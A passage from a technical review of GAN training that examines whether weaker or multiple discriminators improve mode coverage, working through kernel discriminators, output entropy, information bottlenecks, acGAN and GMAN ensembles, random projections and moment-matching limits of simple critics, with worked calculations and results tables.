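Noise also makes the missing mode harder to detect. Blurring reduces the divergence between the data and the generated distribution from 0.22 to about 0.10. The generator's gradient is now useful, but the discriminator detects less than half of the original difference. Noise hides fine detail even more. If the generator made its clusters twice as wide as the real ones, with a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.5, the blurred clusters would be only 4% too wide.

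Adding noise helps only up to a point. The slope at −3 peaks at about 0.09 when the blurred clusters have a standard deviation of 3.75. It falls to 0.03 at a standard deviation of 10, because the two distributions are then almost identical.

This calculation uses an optimal discriminator of unlimited capacity, so a coarse view of the data does not require a small network. The two-parameter discriminator is small and also provides a slope, but it does so by fitting a straight line to the data rather than blurring them. If the generator placed all its samples around 0, midway between the clusters, the best straight line would be flat and the discriminator would output ½ everywhere. An optimal discriminator on the blurred data could still tell the generator's central cluster from the two outer clusters of real data.

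### How coarse is too coarse?

Becker, Pandit and colleagues (2022), in *Instability and Local Minima in GAN Training with Kernel Discriminators*, studied coarseness in a simplified GAN. Their discriminator uses a kernel, a function that measures how close two points are:

K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²))

Each update raises the discriminator's score around every real point and lowers it around every generated one. These changes fade over a distance of about σ, the kernel width. Each generated point then moves in the direction that most increases its score, without a generator network.

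If the kernel is much narrower than the distances between real points, at most one real point affects each generated point. Becker and colleagues prove that if a region around a real point contains more generated probability mass than real mass, the generated points cannot all settle exactly on the real point, because the surplus makes that position unstable. The surplus could in principle move to other modes, but they also prove that a limited number of generated points can settle in a stable arrangement around the real point, at a distance proportional to the kernel width. They call this approximate mode collapse. With a very narrow kernel, gradient descent keeps the generated points almost on top of one another.

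With a narrow kernel, a generated point can also end up too far from all other points to be influenced by them. Its movement then depends only on its own past positions. The discriminator has lowered the scores it gives to those positions, so following the gradient takes the point further away from them, and it can keep moving in a straight line indefinitely.

A wide kernel avoids both failures but makes the final approach slow. Consider one real and one generated point a distance r apart, with the discriminator trained to convergence. Differentiating the generator's loss in the paper gives a gradient proportional to

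(r/σ²) · exp(−r²/(2σ²))

At r = 6, the gradient is about 10⁻³⁰ for a kernel width of 0.5 and 0.09 for a width of 3. At r = 0.1, the narrow kernel gives the larger gradient, 0.39 compared with 0.011 for the wide one. The wide kernel can reach a distant mode, but it provides about 35 times less gradient for correcting a small error.

Becker and colleagues ran 100 trials at each of a range of kernel widths, with four real points on a circle and with ten on a sphere in ten dimensions. The error was high for both very narrow and very wide kernels. With very narrow kernels, the generated points could end up further from the real ones than they started. In one plotted run of the circle test, at a width of 0.6, two generated points converged on the same real point. With very wide kernels, the discriminator could not properly tell the distributions apart, and the points oscillated. The discriminator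 had the same number of features at every width, so these differences came from the kernel width and not from the parameter count.

A follow-up test on the circle did vary capacity, replacing the kernel with fully connected networks of different depths and 400 units per layer. Discriminators with one or two layers barely reduced the distance between the generated and real distributions, while a discriminator with four layers reduced it much more. Becker and colleagues explain that very wide networks behave like kernels whose width shrinks as layers are added, so the shallow networks failed in the same way as overly wide kernels. This result counts against the idea that the weakest discriminator gives the most useful feedback. The evidence is limited because the test had only four real points and no generator network, and the generated points started at random positions instead of on one mode.

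The same paper suggests adding a wide and a narrow kernel. In an experiment with one real point and one generated point starting 10 units away, a kernel that combined widths of 0.1, 1 and 10 let the generated point progress quickly both far from the real point and close to it. With a single width, the point failed to converge at 0.1 and converged slowly at 1 and 10. The experiment supports using several scales at once, which is also the aim of training with several discriminators, but it could not test mode coverage because it had only one real point.

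### Three meanings of entropy

Doan and colleagues also claim that weaker discriminators have higher entropy and that this improves mode coverage. The natural reading is output entropy, which in bits is

H(D) = −D·log₂ D − (1 − D)·log₂(1 − D)

The entropy of the discriminator's output is 1 bit when D = ½ and 0 when D is 0 or 1. The table compares this entropy with the slope that generated samples receive at x = −3.

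| Discriminator | D at −3 | Output entropy at −3 (bits) | Slope of the log-odds at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal, two-cluster data | 0.333 | 0.92 | 1.3 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| Two parameters, same data | 0.336 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Optimal, noise on both sides | 0.362 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| Optimal, all real data at 3 | 5 × 10⁻³² | practically 0 | 24 |
| Constant ½ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Entropy depends on the value of D at a point, whereas the generator's feedback depends on how the score changes around that point. The constant discriminator has the highest possible entropy and provides no gradient. The optimal discriminator on the original data has an entropy of 0.92 bits and almost no gradient, while the two-parameter one has nearly the same entropy and a substantial gradient. The steepest slope comes from a discriminator whose output is close to 0 or 1.

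The proof that Doan and colleagues offer concerns a different quantity. They state that adding white noise to the inputs raises the discriminator's entropy, and their supplement supports this with the entropy power inequality:

exp(2h(X + ε)/n) ≥ exp(2h(X)/n) + exp(2h(ε)/n)

X is the data, ε is independent Gaussian noise, n is the number of dimensions, and h is differential entropy, a measure of how spread out a continuous distribution is. The last term is positive, so h(X + ε) is greater than h(X), which proves that noisy data are more spread out than clean data. The proof doesn't involve the discriminator's output or capacity, so it doesn't establish that weak discriminators have higher output entropy.

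Adding the same kind of noise to the real and generated distributions can never lower the average output entropy of an optimal discriminator. Over an equal mixture of real and generated samples, this average is 1 bit minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits, and the noise can never increase that divergence. In the two-cluster example, the average rises from 0.69 to 0.86 bits.

A similar argument applies to capacity under ideal conditions. Suppose a large network can represent every function that a small one can, both reach their best possible objective, and both can freely rescale their raw scores. Each network's average output entropy then equals its average classification loss. The large network's loss cannot be higher than the small one's, so the small network has at least as much output entropy on average. In the two-cluster example, the two-parameter discriminator averages 0.71 bits,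 against 0.69 for the optimal one. The claim about weak discriminators can therefore be true on average, but the difference here is too small to explain the very large difference in slope. Real networks also rarely reach their best objective, and noise can distort the comparison. When Doan and colleagues added noise to the discriminators' inputs, they gave the weakest discriminator the most.

Durugkar, Gemp and Mahadevan (2016), in *Generative Multi-Adversarial Networks*, use entropy in yet another sense. They start from the problem that Sinn and Rawat later analysed, that with finite data and unlimited capacity the best generator only reproduces the training examples. A discriminator of limited capacity cannot represent isolated points exactly, so it implies a more spread-out data distribution. Rearranging the formula for the optimal discriminator gives the distribution that discriminator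 i implies:

p_i(x) = q(x) · D_i(x) / (1 − D_i(x))

Durugkar and colleagues propose training several limited discriminators that settle on different solutions. Each discriminator implies a data distribution, and averaging these distributions spreads probability over the space between the training examples, which raises the entropy of the implied data distribution. They illustrate this with nine data points on a line and three discriminators, each of which fits some regions closely and others loosely.

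The entropy of an averaged distribution is at least the average of the separate entropies, which supports a modest version of this claim but does not show that the extra spread is correct. Probability placed between two examples may represent real variation missing from the dataset, or it may fill a true gap between modes and encourage unrealistic samples. Durugkar and colleagues say only that they expect the averaged distribution to fit better under reasonable assumptions about the data.

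One argument is that a discriminator much better than the generator rejects every sample, which shows where the generator should produce less but not where it should produce more. A more lenient discriminator accepts some samples, which shows roughly where to produce more. If the generator trains on the average of the original losses from several discriminators, its gradient becomes negligible only when all of them confidently reject its samples. One lenient discriminator can therefore keep training going if its score has a useful slope where the samples lie.

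### Limiting information instead of capacity

A large discriminator can be kept uncertain by directly limiting how much information about each image it uses. Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, split the discriminator into an encoder and a simple classifier. The encoder turns an image x into a Gaussian distribution E(z|x) over a vector z. The classifier receives a random draw from this distribution and estimates the probability that the image is real. During training, the encoder must satisfy

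average of KL(E(z|x) ‖ N(0, I)) ≤ I_c

where the average covers equal numbers of real and generated images, and N(0, I) is a standard Gaussian, the same for every image. This average is an upper bound on the information that z carries about x, so I_c acts as an information budget. If the discriminator exceeds the budget, the training procedure automatically increases the penalty on the KL term, and it relaxes the penalty when the discriminator uses less.

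A discriminator needs 1 bit (0.69 nats) of information about each image to separate real from generated images perfectly, so a smaller budget makes perfect separation impossible. The budget also limits which differences the discriminator can detect. Since z cannot contain more information about whether an image is real than about the image itself, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real and generated encodings is at most the budget, I_c. Peng and colleagues used a budget of 0.1 for CIFAR-10, which limits the divergence to 0.1 nats out of a maximum of 0.69. The divergence in the two-cluster example was also about 0.1 after blurring.

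A network can overcome noise of a fixed size in a hidden layer by learning features so large that the noise hardly matters. The bottleneck's KL term discourages this by penalising such features. The encoder can also learn which differences between images to keep, whereas noise added to pixels blurs them all.

Peng and colleagues extend Arjovsky and Bottou's rule for noise to the encodings. They prove that the weight pulling a generated sample's encoding towards a real one never falls below a positive limit, even as the budget approaches zero. They conclude that the gradient does not vanish, but the proof covers only the weights, and the gradient also depends on how the encoding changes with the image. With a budget of zero, every image has the same encoding, so the generator receives no gradient. The proof also requires every image to stay within the budget, while the training method enforces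 the budget only on average.

On CIFAR-10, they compared several ways to stabilise the same basic GAN. The unmodified version reached an FID of 63.6, and fixed noise on the discriminator's final features reduced it to 30.7. A gradient penalty gave 22.6, and adding the bottleneck to the penalty gave 18.1, the best result. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, the bottleneck made little difference, probably because the architecture already suited that dataset. The unmodified GAN scored 7.64, and the version with both the bottleneck and the penalty scored 7.25.

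These results show that a discriminator can give better feedback without having fewer parameters. They are weak evidence about missing modes because, for images, Peng and colleagues reported only FID and did not count modes.

In a related task, a simulated figure learned to copy recorded human movements, with the discriminator's score as its reward. Without the information limit, the discriminator became almost perfectly accurate. With the limit, its accuracy settled at about 80% and the figure copied the movements more closely. When the penalty was instead fixed at a high value to test too strong a restriction, the figure learned faster at first but ended up performing worse.

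## What did training with a mix of weak and strong discriminators show?

Doan and colleagues tested their claim by training one generator against several discriminators of different sizes at once. The generator recovered more modes than it did against a single discriminator. But they also changed the number of discriminators and how the algorithm combined their feedback. Later ensembles of equal-capacity discriminators also improved coverage.

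### GMAN, the forerunner

The design builds on the Generative Multi-Adversarial Network, or GMAN, from Durugkar and colleagues. GMAN trains N discriminators, each with its own value V_i of the usual GAN objective. The better discriminator i separates real from generated samples, the higher V_i is. The generator minimises a weighted average of these values, with the weights

w_i = exp(λV_i) / Σ_j exp(λV_j)

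At λ = 0 every discriminator has equal weight, and the generator trains against the mean. As λ grows, the weight shifts to the discriminator with the highest V_i, and in the limit the generator trains against that one alone. Training against the maximum is closest to the theory, which assumes the best possible discriminator, but Durugkar and colleagues suspected that it was too harsh for a generator that is still learning.

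Their reason is that rejecting every sample does not show the generator where to add probability. Probability removed from one region must also be added to another, which may not contain real data either. This argument treats the feedback as an accept-or-reject decision on each sample, but the generator receives a gradient, which can point towards the real data even when the discriminator rejects every sample.

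GMAN can use the original loss, because one fooled discriminator is enough to keep the generator learning. For a single sample, the generator's part of the mean objective is

(1/N) · Σ_i log(1 − D_i) = (1/N) · log[(1 − D_1)(1 − D_2) … (1 − D_N)]

Its derivative with respect to the raw score of discriminator i is −D_i/N. Suppose four strict discriminators give a sample a 0.001 probability of being real and a lenient fifth gives it 0.3. If all five scores have the same slope, the gradient is about 60 times as large as with one strict discriminator alone. Raising λ cancels this advantage. If the strict discriminators give real images a probability of 0.999 and the lenient one gives them 0.7, the lenient one's weight falls from 0.2 at λ = 0 to 0.11 at λ = 1 and 0.0002 at λ = 10.

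On MNIST, larger ensembles of discriminators reached a steady state in about half as many iterations as a single discriminator. A version that adjusted λ during training produced the best generator, but in one comparison an ordinary GAN with one discriminator ranked above the version that used a plain mean. Durugkar and colleagues ranked the generators by testing each against discriminators trained with another generator, a method that does not count modes. Their discriminators differed in the number of filters, in dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and in the part of each batch they received, so the results do not isolate the effect of capacity.

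### acGAN, weights that follow the generator's progress

Doan and colleagues call their algorithm Adaptative Curriculum GAN, or acGAN. It uses discriminators of increasing capacity and gives more weight to those against which the generator is currently making progress. After each generator update, every discriminator earns a reward equal to the rise in the average probability it gives to generated samples:

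R_i(t) = E_z[D_i(G_t(z)) − D_i(G_{t−1}(z))]

Individual rewards are noisy, so the algorithm keeps a moving average:

Q_i(t) = α·R_i(t) + (1 − α)·Q_i(t − 1)

The Hedge algorithm, a standard rule for dividing trust among several advisers, turns these averages into weights:

π_i(t) = exp(λQ_i(t)) / Σ_j exp(λQ_j(t))

The experiments used α = 0.01, which averages rewards over roughly the last hundred steps, and λ = 15, which gives one discriminator three times the weight of another when its average reward is about 0.07 higher. All weights stay equal during a warm-up of 15 steps per discriminator, so that no discriminator dominates before the others have trained. Afterwards the generator minimises the weighted sum of the non-saturating losses. The weights also scale the discriminators' own updates, and each discriminator receives only part of each batch.

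GMAN with a positive λ gives more weight to the discriminator that best separates real from generated samples, while acGAN gives more weight to the one whose score the generator is raising fastest. acGAN uses the non-saturating loss, so the generator receives almost the full gradient of even a strict discriminator's score. GMAN's argument about one fooled discriminator therefore does not apply to acGAN. If weak discriminators help acGAN, it must be because their scores have better gradients at the generator's samples.

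### Recovering modes that the generator had dropped

In the most direct experiment, Doan and colleagues trained a generator on only two clusters from a ring of eight, then switched to data from all eight. They continued training it either against one discriminator with three layers of 400 units or, using acGAN, against three discriminators with one, two and three such layers. The generator learned to produce two of the six missing modes with the single discriminator and all six with acGAN.

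Doan and colleagues also mapped the gradient norm of each discriminator's probability across the plane. Weaker discriminators had smoother maps. The single discriminator had very steep gradients, including some around modes that the generator did not produce. It had therefore detected those modes, but the steep regions contained no generated samples to move. In maps from a training run with three discriminators, the strongest one also represented all eight modes before the generator had learned them. Doan and colleagues infer that the generator dropped modes for some reason other than the discriminator failing to detect them.

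This agrees with the calculation for two clusters, in which the optimal discriminator detects the missing cluster but is flat at the covered one. However, the maps are limited evidence of what the generator received, because they show the size of the gradient but not its direction. They also show the slope of the probability, which can be close to zero where the non-saturating loss still gives the generator a strong gradient.

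The three discriminators in this experiment, each with two inputs and one output unit, had about 1,600, 162,000 and 322,000 parameters. The single discriminator was as large as the largest of them, so acGAN added two smaller networks and a weighting rule, and either could explain the difference in results. Training with three copies of the largest network under the same weighting would have shown whether the smaller sizes mattered. Doan and colleagues also did not test whether the weakest discriminator could recover modes on its own.

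In another experiment on the ring, the generator covered all eight modes when noise was added to the discriminators' inputs. The noise degraded the samples, so it was reduced as training went on.

### The 25-cluster grid

Doan and colleagues then trained generators from scratch on a grid of 25 clusters. The discriminators in the mix had two, three and four layers of 512 units.

| Training | Modes covered | Good samples | Fréchet distance |
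|---|---|---|---|
| One discriminator | 17 | 88% | 7.28 |
| Three, equal weights | 20 | 93.4% | 6.64 |
| Three, acGAN | 25 | 92.9% | 6.65 |

The mix improved coverage without lowering sample quality, but each row comes from a single run. The runs that covered 20 and 25 modes used the same set of discriminators, so the gain came from the weighting or chance, not capacity. The Fréchet distance, which here compares the means and covariances of the points themselves, barely differed between the two runs.

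The three discriminators in this test had about 265,000, 527,000 and 790,000 parameters. The smallest, the "weak" one, was more than 160 times the size of the smallest in the ring experiment, although the data still had only two coordinates.

In a more recent test on a grid of 25 clusters, coverage depended strongly on the loss. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) reports that a GAN with one discriminator and the non-saturating loss covered 6.0 ± 1.4 clusters, while WGAN-GP, a Wasserstein GAN that penalises steep gradients, covered all 25 in each of three runs. Full coverage of such a grid therefore doesn't require several discriminators or a weak one.

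### How weak were the discriminators for images?

On Stacked-MNIST, acGAN covered all 1,000 modes, averaged over ten runs, with either three or five discriminators. Doan and colleagues describe these networks layer by layer, so one can count their parameters. A convolutional layer has as many weights as the product of its input channels, its output channels and the area of its kernel, the small window of pixels that it processes at once. For example, a layer from 256 to 512 channels with 4 × 4 kernels has 256 × 512 × 16, or about 2.1 million weights. Adding up the layers gives the following totals, without the small number of biases and normalisation parameters:

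| Discriminator | Kernel size | Convolutions before the output layer | Weights (millions) | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 × 8 | 2 | 0.54 | Mix of five |
| 2 | 6 × 6 | 3 | 1.48 | Mix of five |
| 3 | 6 × 6 | 3 | 1.49 | Both mixes |
| 4 | 4 × 4 | 4 | 2.76 | Both mixes |
| 5 | 4 × 4 | 4 | 2.76 | Both mixes |

The three discriminators in the mix cover a narrow range of sizes for a test of weak against strong discriminators. Two have about 2.8 million weights each, differing by only about 6,000 in the output layer, and the third has about 1.5 million.

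The mix of five added the two smallest networks. Coverage was already complete, so it could not improve, but the proportions of the modes became slightly less accurate, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and generated proportions rising from 0.074 to 0.097. This is the paper's only comparison that adds weaker discriminators to a mix on a dataset with countable modes, and they did not appear to help.

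For comparison, Doan and colleagues list published results, such as 99 modes for DCGAN with one discriminator. PacGAN, whose single discriminator judges several samples together, also covered all 1,000. Doan and colleagues do not report results on this dataset for an equally weighted mix or for any of their discriminators alone, so it is unclear how much the mixture of sizes contributed.

### CIFAR-10 and the order of the weights

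On CIFAR-10, Doan and colleagues trained each method five times for 50 epochs and recorded the lowest FID of each run. The table gives the averages.

| Method | One discriminator | Three discriminators | Five discriminators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 4.80 | – | – |
| WGAN-GP | 4.08 | – | – |
| Equal weights | – | 4.41 | 3.72 |
| GMAN | – | 4.59 | 4.42 |
| acGAN | – | 3.66 | 3.34 |

acGAN had the best average with both three and five discriminators. With five, however, its runs ranged from 2.62 to 4.14, while those with equal weights ranged from 3.42 to 4.37, so five runs are too few to establish the smaller differences. A single discriminator with a gradient penalty also did better than three discriminators with equal weights.

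These scores are not comparable with most published FIDs because they use features from a CIFAR-10 ResNet classifier instead of Inception-v3, and only 1,000 samples per measurement. Taking the lowest of 50 noisy measurements also makes every method look better than it is and favours methods whose scores fluctuate more. FID mixes quality and coverage, so the table cannot show which improved.

The discriminators' capacities are uncertain here too. Doan and colleagues report that the two additional discriminators in the mix of three had kernels of size 6 and 8, but they do not give the number of layers. If the depth and number of filters stayed the same, the larger kernels would have given the supposedly weaker networks more parameters.

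The weights changed in the predicted order. With two discriminators, the weak one dominated at first, then the strong one dominated for longer, and by the end both had equal weight. The pattern with three was similar. On CelebA, the dominant discriminator changed several times before the weights became equal. Doan and colleagues interpret this as a curriculum in which the generator learns coverage from the weak discriminators and detail from the strong ones, and take the equal final weights as a sign that all the discriminators contribute.

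A simpler explanation, based on the formulas, is that the reward measures changes in probability, and the probability hardly changes while a discriminator confidently rejects the samples. The reward therefore tends to favour less certain discriminators early on, whether or not they lead the generator to new modes. Once the generator's scores are no longer rising with any discriminator, all the averages Q_i approach zero and the weights become equal by construction. The order of the weights shows which discriminators were giving the generator rising scores, but not which ones improved its mode coverage.

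### Restricting the input instead of the network

An ensemble can keep its discriminators from distinguishing real images from generated ones too easily without making any of the networks small. In *Stabilizing GAN Training with Multiple Random Projections*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Chakrabarti (2017) gave each discriminator a different low-dimensional projection of every image. They argued that severely limiting the architecture instead would also limit what the discriminator could learn about the data and pass on to the generator.

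Each discriminator had its own set of random 8 × 8 filters, drawn before training and then kept fixed. The filters turned a 64 × 64 colour portrait with 12,288 values into a single-channel 32 × 32 image with 1,024 values. The discriminators were ordinary convolutional networks with one layer fewer than the standard discriminator, to suit the smaller input. The generator minimised the average of its non-saturating losses against the discriminators.

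The two-cluster example shows how this can help. The clusters are 6 units apart in a plane, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, and the generator covers only one. Each discriminator receives only a point's position along one randomly chosen line. Along a line at about 80° to the axis through both clusters, the projected centres are just 1 unit apart. The formula for overlapping modes then gives the optimal discriminator a slope of 0.48 at the covered centre. Most of this slope points sideways, but a component of 0.08 points towards the missing cluster. The sideways components from mirror-image lines cancel when the generator averages the losses.

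About one random line in five gives a slope above 0.01. Along most of the others, the clusters remain far apart, so the discriminator easily detects the missing cluster but gives almost no gradient. The ensemble can therefore detect the missing cluster and lead the generator towards it, even though every discriminator in this calculation has unlimited capacity.

Neyshabur and colleagues prove that at the optimum, the generated distribution matches the data under every projection. Matching K projections does not guarantee matching the full distribution, so they also bound the remaining difference between the two densities. The bound is proportional to

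1 / K^(1/(d − m))

where d is the dimension of the images and m that of the projections. For their portraits, d − m is 11,264, so increasing K from 1 to 48 lowers the bound by only about 0.03%. They present the result as rough intuition, and at this scale it offers no practical guarantee.

With one standard discriminator, the generated portraits were best after about 40,000 iterations and then got worse. When several discriminators each saw a projection of the images, the portraits kept improving until training ended at 100,000 iterations. Using 12 discriminators left fine noise in the images, which diminished with 24 and 48. However, using 48 raised the time per iteration from 0.6 to 11.2 seconds. Neyshabur and colleagues judged the images by eye and did not measure mode coverage.

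Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-objective training of Generative Adversarial Networks with multiple discriminators*, supplied that measure. The team, which included Doan, gave discriminators of identical architecture different random projections. They replaced the average of the losses with

L_G = −Σ_k log(η − l_k)

where l_k is the generator's loss against discriminator k and η is a number larger than all of these losses. The gradient of each loss has the weight 1/(η − l_k), so the discriminators against which the generator does worst count most. On Stacked-MNIST, they counted modes in 10,000 generated images and averaged over ten runs:

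| Discriminators | Modes (of 1,000) | Divergence from the real proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 679 | 1.139 |
| 16 | 998 | 0.120 |
| 24 | 998 | 0.116 |

In this experiment, coverage rose sharply with the number of discriminators, although none was weaker than the rest and the weighting favoured the strictest. Albuquerque and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra capacity of a larger ensemble, which is nearly the reverse of the argument for weak discriminators. Adding discriminators also added projections, and the experiment does not separate these two effects. The number of modes covered also depends on the sample size. With 26,000 images, a generator trained with eight discriminators covered 777 modes.

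In a test on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, going from 1 to 24 discriminators reduced the FID of an ordinary GAN from 4.22 to 1.89, again with ResNet features. Each training step needed about six times the computation and more than four times the memory. On CIFAR-10 at its original size, 24 discriminators gave a standard FID of 24.90. A single discriminator with spectral normalisation, which bounds the slope by limiting the size of each layer's weights, came close at 25.29 with much less computation and memory.

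### Dividing the data among equal discriminators

Discriminators that share an architecture and all take full images as input can still differ if they train on different data. *MCL-GAN* (Choi and Han, 2021) assigns each real image to the discriminator that gives it the highest probability of being real. Only that discriminator learns to accept the image, while the others learn to output one half for it. All of them learn to reject generated samples. The generator gets its main feedback on each sample from the discriminator that scores it highest.

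A temporary penalty keeps one discriminator from ending up with all the images early in training. The discriminators share every layer except the last, so the ensemble is only slightly larger than a single network. When 20 discriminators were available for data arranged in a ring of eight clusters, each cluster got one or two discriminators of its own.

Choi and Han also tested random assignment, which makes it possible to separate the benefit of having several discriminators from the benefit of specialisation. The table gives recall and precision with five discriminators and the standard GAN loss. Both are summary scores from a precision–recall curve, so they are not comparable with Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' metric.

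| Discriminators | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.896 / 0.778 | 0.936 / 0.900 | 0.834 / 0.839 |
| Five, random assignment | 0.971 / 0.954 | 0.930 / 0.917 | 0.930 / 0.946 |
| Five, specialised | 0.985 / 0.977 | 0.977 / 0.929 | 0.955 / 0.957 |

On MNIST and CelebA, random assignment alone provided about four fifths of the gain in recall. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the whole gain came from specialisation. Precision rose along with recall on all three datasets. Since the five discriminators had equal capacity, none of these gains required a weak one. Leniency may still have played a part, because the specialised version takes its feedback from the highest-scoring discriminator. When Choi and Han used the lowest-scoring one instead, recall on MNIST was only 0.913.

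Adding discriminators did not always improve FID, where lower is better. On CelebA, FID was 16.88 with five specialised discriminators and 21.18 with ten. On CIFAR-10, GMAN with ten discriminators reached an FID of 37.11, compared with 37.70 for a single discriminator and 26.87 for ten specialised ones. *Sign Language Video Synthesis via Loss-Guided Multi-Expert GANs* (2026) gives a possible reason for GMAN's result: discriminators that train independently, as they do in GMAN, often provide redundant feedback.

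Different losses can also make discriminators complementary. *Marginal Calibration Masks Generator Differences in Held-Out Evaluation of Multivariate Time Series* (2026) cites D2GAN as an example that improved coverage over the ordinary GAN. D2GAN's two discriminators have opposite objectives, which together make the generator minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions. One direction mainly penalises unrealistic samples and the other mainly missing modes, so the discriminators have the complementary roles that Doan and colleagues expected of strong and weak discriminators, without differing in capacity.

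### When one discriminator takes over

An ensemble can also lose its variety during training. In *ApproxED*, Martin and Sandholm (2023) studied a general method for training players in games, where each player trains against the best of several candidate responses. If one candidate is always the best, the others are never updated, and the ensemble behaves like a single opponent. They observed this in some games and prevented it by training every candidate, with more training for the higher-ranked ones. The warm-up in acGAN guards against the same problem, but only at the start of training.

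They applied the method to GANs with ten equally large candidates each for the generator and the discriminator, on toy datasets that included a ring of eight clusters and a grid of nine. The generated points were closer to the data in Wasserstein distance than with the other training methods they tried. They did not count modes, but the result is further evidence that an ensemble of discriminators can help even when the generator trains against the strictest one.

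*Multi-population GAN Training* (2025) did count modes. It reports that several generators trained with several discriminators covered all eight clusters of a simple dataset at every ensemble size tested. Because the setup also used multiple generators, this coverage cannot be attributed to the discriminators alone.

The final model in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, a newer GAN with a single discriminator, also matched acGAN's coverage of Stacked-MNIST. It reproduced the proportions of the modes more closely, with a divergence of 0.029 compared with 0.074 for acGAN's best mix.

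## What can a weak discriminator fail to detect?

A weak discriminator can give the same average score to real data and to samples from a generator that omits most modes. The generator then gains nothing by producing the missing modes. Doan and colleagues' experiments were unlikely to reveal this problem, because every mix of discriminators they used included at least one large one.

### Neural net distance

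Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, introduced a distance between distributions that depends on the discriminator. Let F be the set of functions that a given discriminator architecture can represent, with scores between 0 and 1. The distance is the largest difference in average score that any of these functions achieves:

d_F(p, q) = max over D in F of |E_{x∼p}[D(x)] − E_{x∼q}[D(x)]|

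d_F is the neural net distance when F consists of neural networks with a limited number of parameters, and the Wasserstein distance when F contains every function with a slope of at most 1. A version of the formula with logarithms gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence when F contains all functions.

Adding discriminators to F cannot decrease the distance. A distance of zero means that no discriminator in F can tell the distributions apart, though a more powerful one might. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the same point about a small distance, which means either that the generator is close to the data or that F is too weak to detect the difference.

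*Approximation and Convergence Properties of Generative Adversarial Learning* (2017) describes training against a restricted discriminator as matching generalised moments. An ordinary moment is the average of a power of x, such as x or x². A generalised moment is the average of any fixed function, in this case a discriminator's score. The generator only has to match the data's average for each function in F, the set of allowed discriminators.

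### What simple critics miss

Polynomials make this easy to calculate. Li and Dou (2020) point out in *Making Method of Moments Great Again?* that if F contains the polynomials up to some degree, with bounded coefficients, the distance is zero exactly when all moments up to that degree match. In the two-cluster example, with clusters at −3 and 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the averages of x, x², x³ and x⁴ are 0, 9.25, 0 and about 94.7. The table compares four generators with these data.

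| Generator's output | Linear critic detects it? | Quadratic critic detects it? | Quartic critic detects it? | Wasserstein distance from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left cluster only | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3.0 |
| Always 0 | No | Yes | Yes | 3.0 |
| N(0, 9.25) | No | No | Yes | 1.3 |
| Only −3.20, 0 and 3.20 | No | No | No | 0.5 |

A linear critic detects that the generator covers only the left cluster, because the mean is −3 instead of 0. Its slope also points towards the missing cluster, and the argument for weak discriminators relies on this benefit. But if the generator can only shift its samples, training against this critic moves them to the right until their mean is 0. The samples then lie between the clusters and cover neither mode. The linear critic also cannot distinguish the data from a generator that always outputs 0, although that generator is as far from the data in Wasserstein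 distance as one that covers the left cluster correctly.

A quadratic critic can also detect differences in spread, but it cannot distinguish the real data from a single Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 9.25. That Gaussian reaches both modes but places only about 48% of its samples within 1.5 of either centre, compared with 99.7% of the real data. Doan and colleagues would expect this combination of broad coverage and poor sample quality from a weak discriminator.

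Whether a weak discriminator detects mode collapse depends on where the modes lie. Suppose the data have three equal modes at −3, 0 and 3, and the generator has collapsed onto the middle one. The means match, so a linear critic cannot distinguish the generated samples from the data and gives no gradient. A quadratic critic detects the collapse because the generated samples have a variance of 0.25, while the data have a variance of 6.25.

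Higher-degree critics detect more, but they can still fail to distinguish a generator with very few distinct outputs from the data. In the last row of the table, the generator outputs −3.20 and 3.20 with probability 45.2% each and 0 with probability 9.6%. This distribution matches the first five moments of the data. In general, n well-chosen values on a line can match the first 2n − 1 moments.

### The number of parameters is not the whole story

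A single ReLU neuron, max(wx + b, 0), has two parameters, the same number as a linear critic wx + b, and it detects every generator in the table. For example, the average of max(x, 0) is 1.50 for the data and 1.21 for the Gaussian that the quadratic critic failed to detect.

*On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this result. On a bounded region, single neurons with unrestricted weights can detect any difference between two distributions if their activation function is continuous and not a polynomial. This is because sums of such neurons can approximate every continuous function. If every neuron has the same average on both distributions, so does every continuous function, and the distributions must be identical.

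This result does not extend to the two-parameter discriminator sigmoid(wx + b) when it is trained with the original GAN loss. Zhang and colleagues show that, for this kind of loss, the differences a discriminator can detect depend on the function before its final activation. Here that function is the straight line wx + b, so the discriminator misses the same differences as the linear critic.

Being able to detect a difference in principle does not make the difference large enough to matter in training. Zhang and colleagues measure this with a weighted sum. If a function g equals w₀ + Σ w_i f_i, where every f_i belongs to F, then

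|E_p[g] − E_q[g]| ≤ (Σ |w_i|) · d_F(p, q)

For example, a triangular bump of height 1 over the gap from −1.5 to 1.5 is a sum of three ReLU neurons with slope 1 and weights 2/3, −4/3 and 2/3. The absolute weights add up to 8/3, so the bump's average can differ between the two distributions by at most 8/3 times the neural net distance for single neurons. A more complicated function generally needs a larger sum of absolute weights, so its average can differ a lot even when the neural net distance is small. If the discriminators are larger networks, a weighted sum of them can represent the same function with smaller weights, which makes the guarantee stronger.

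The guarantee for a single-neuron discriminator weakens rapidly as the dimension grows. Zhang and colleagues compare the distance it measures with the bounded Lipschitz distance, which is similar to the Wasserstein distance but also limits the size of the scores. If the single-neuron distance is ε, the bounded Lipschitz distance in d dimensions is at most about ε^(2/(d+3)), ignoring constants and logarithms. For ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.1 in one dimension and 0.91 in a hundred, which is practically useless. Single neurons may do better than this on real images, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

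### Large critics that learn simple functions

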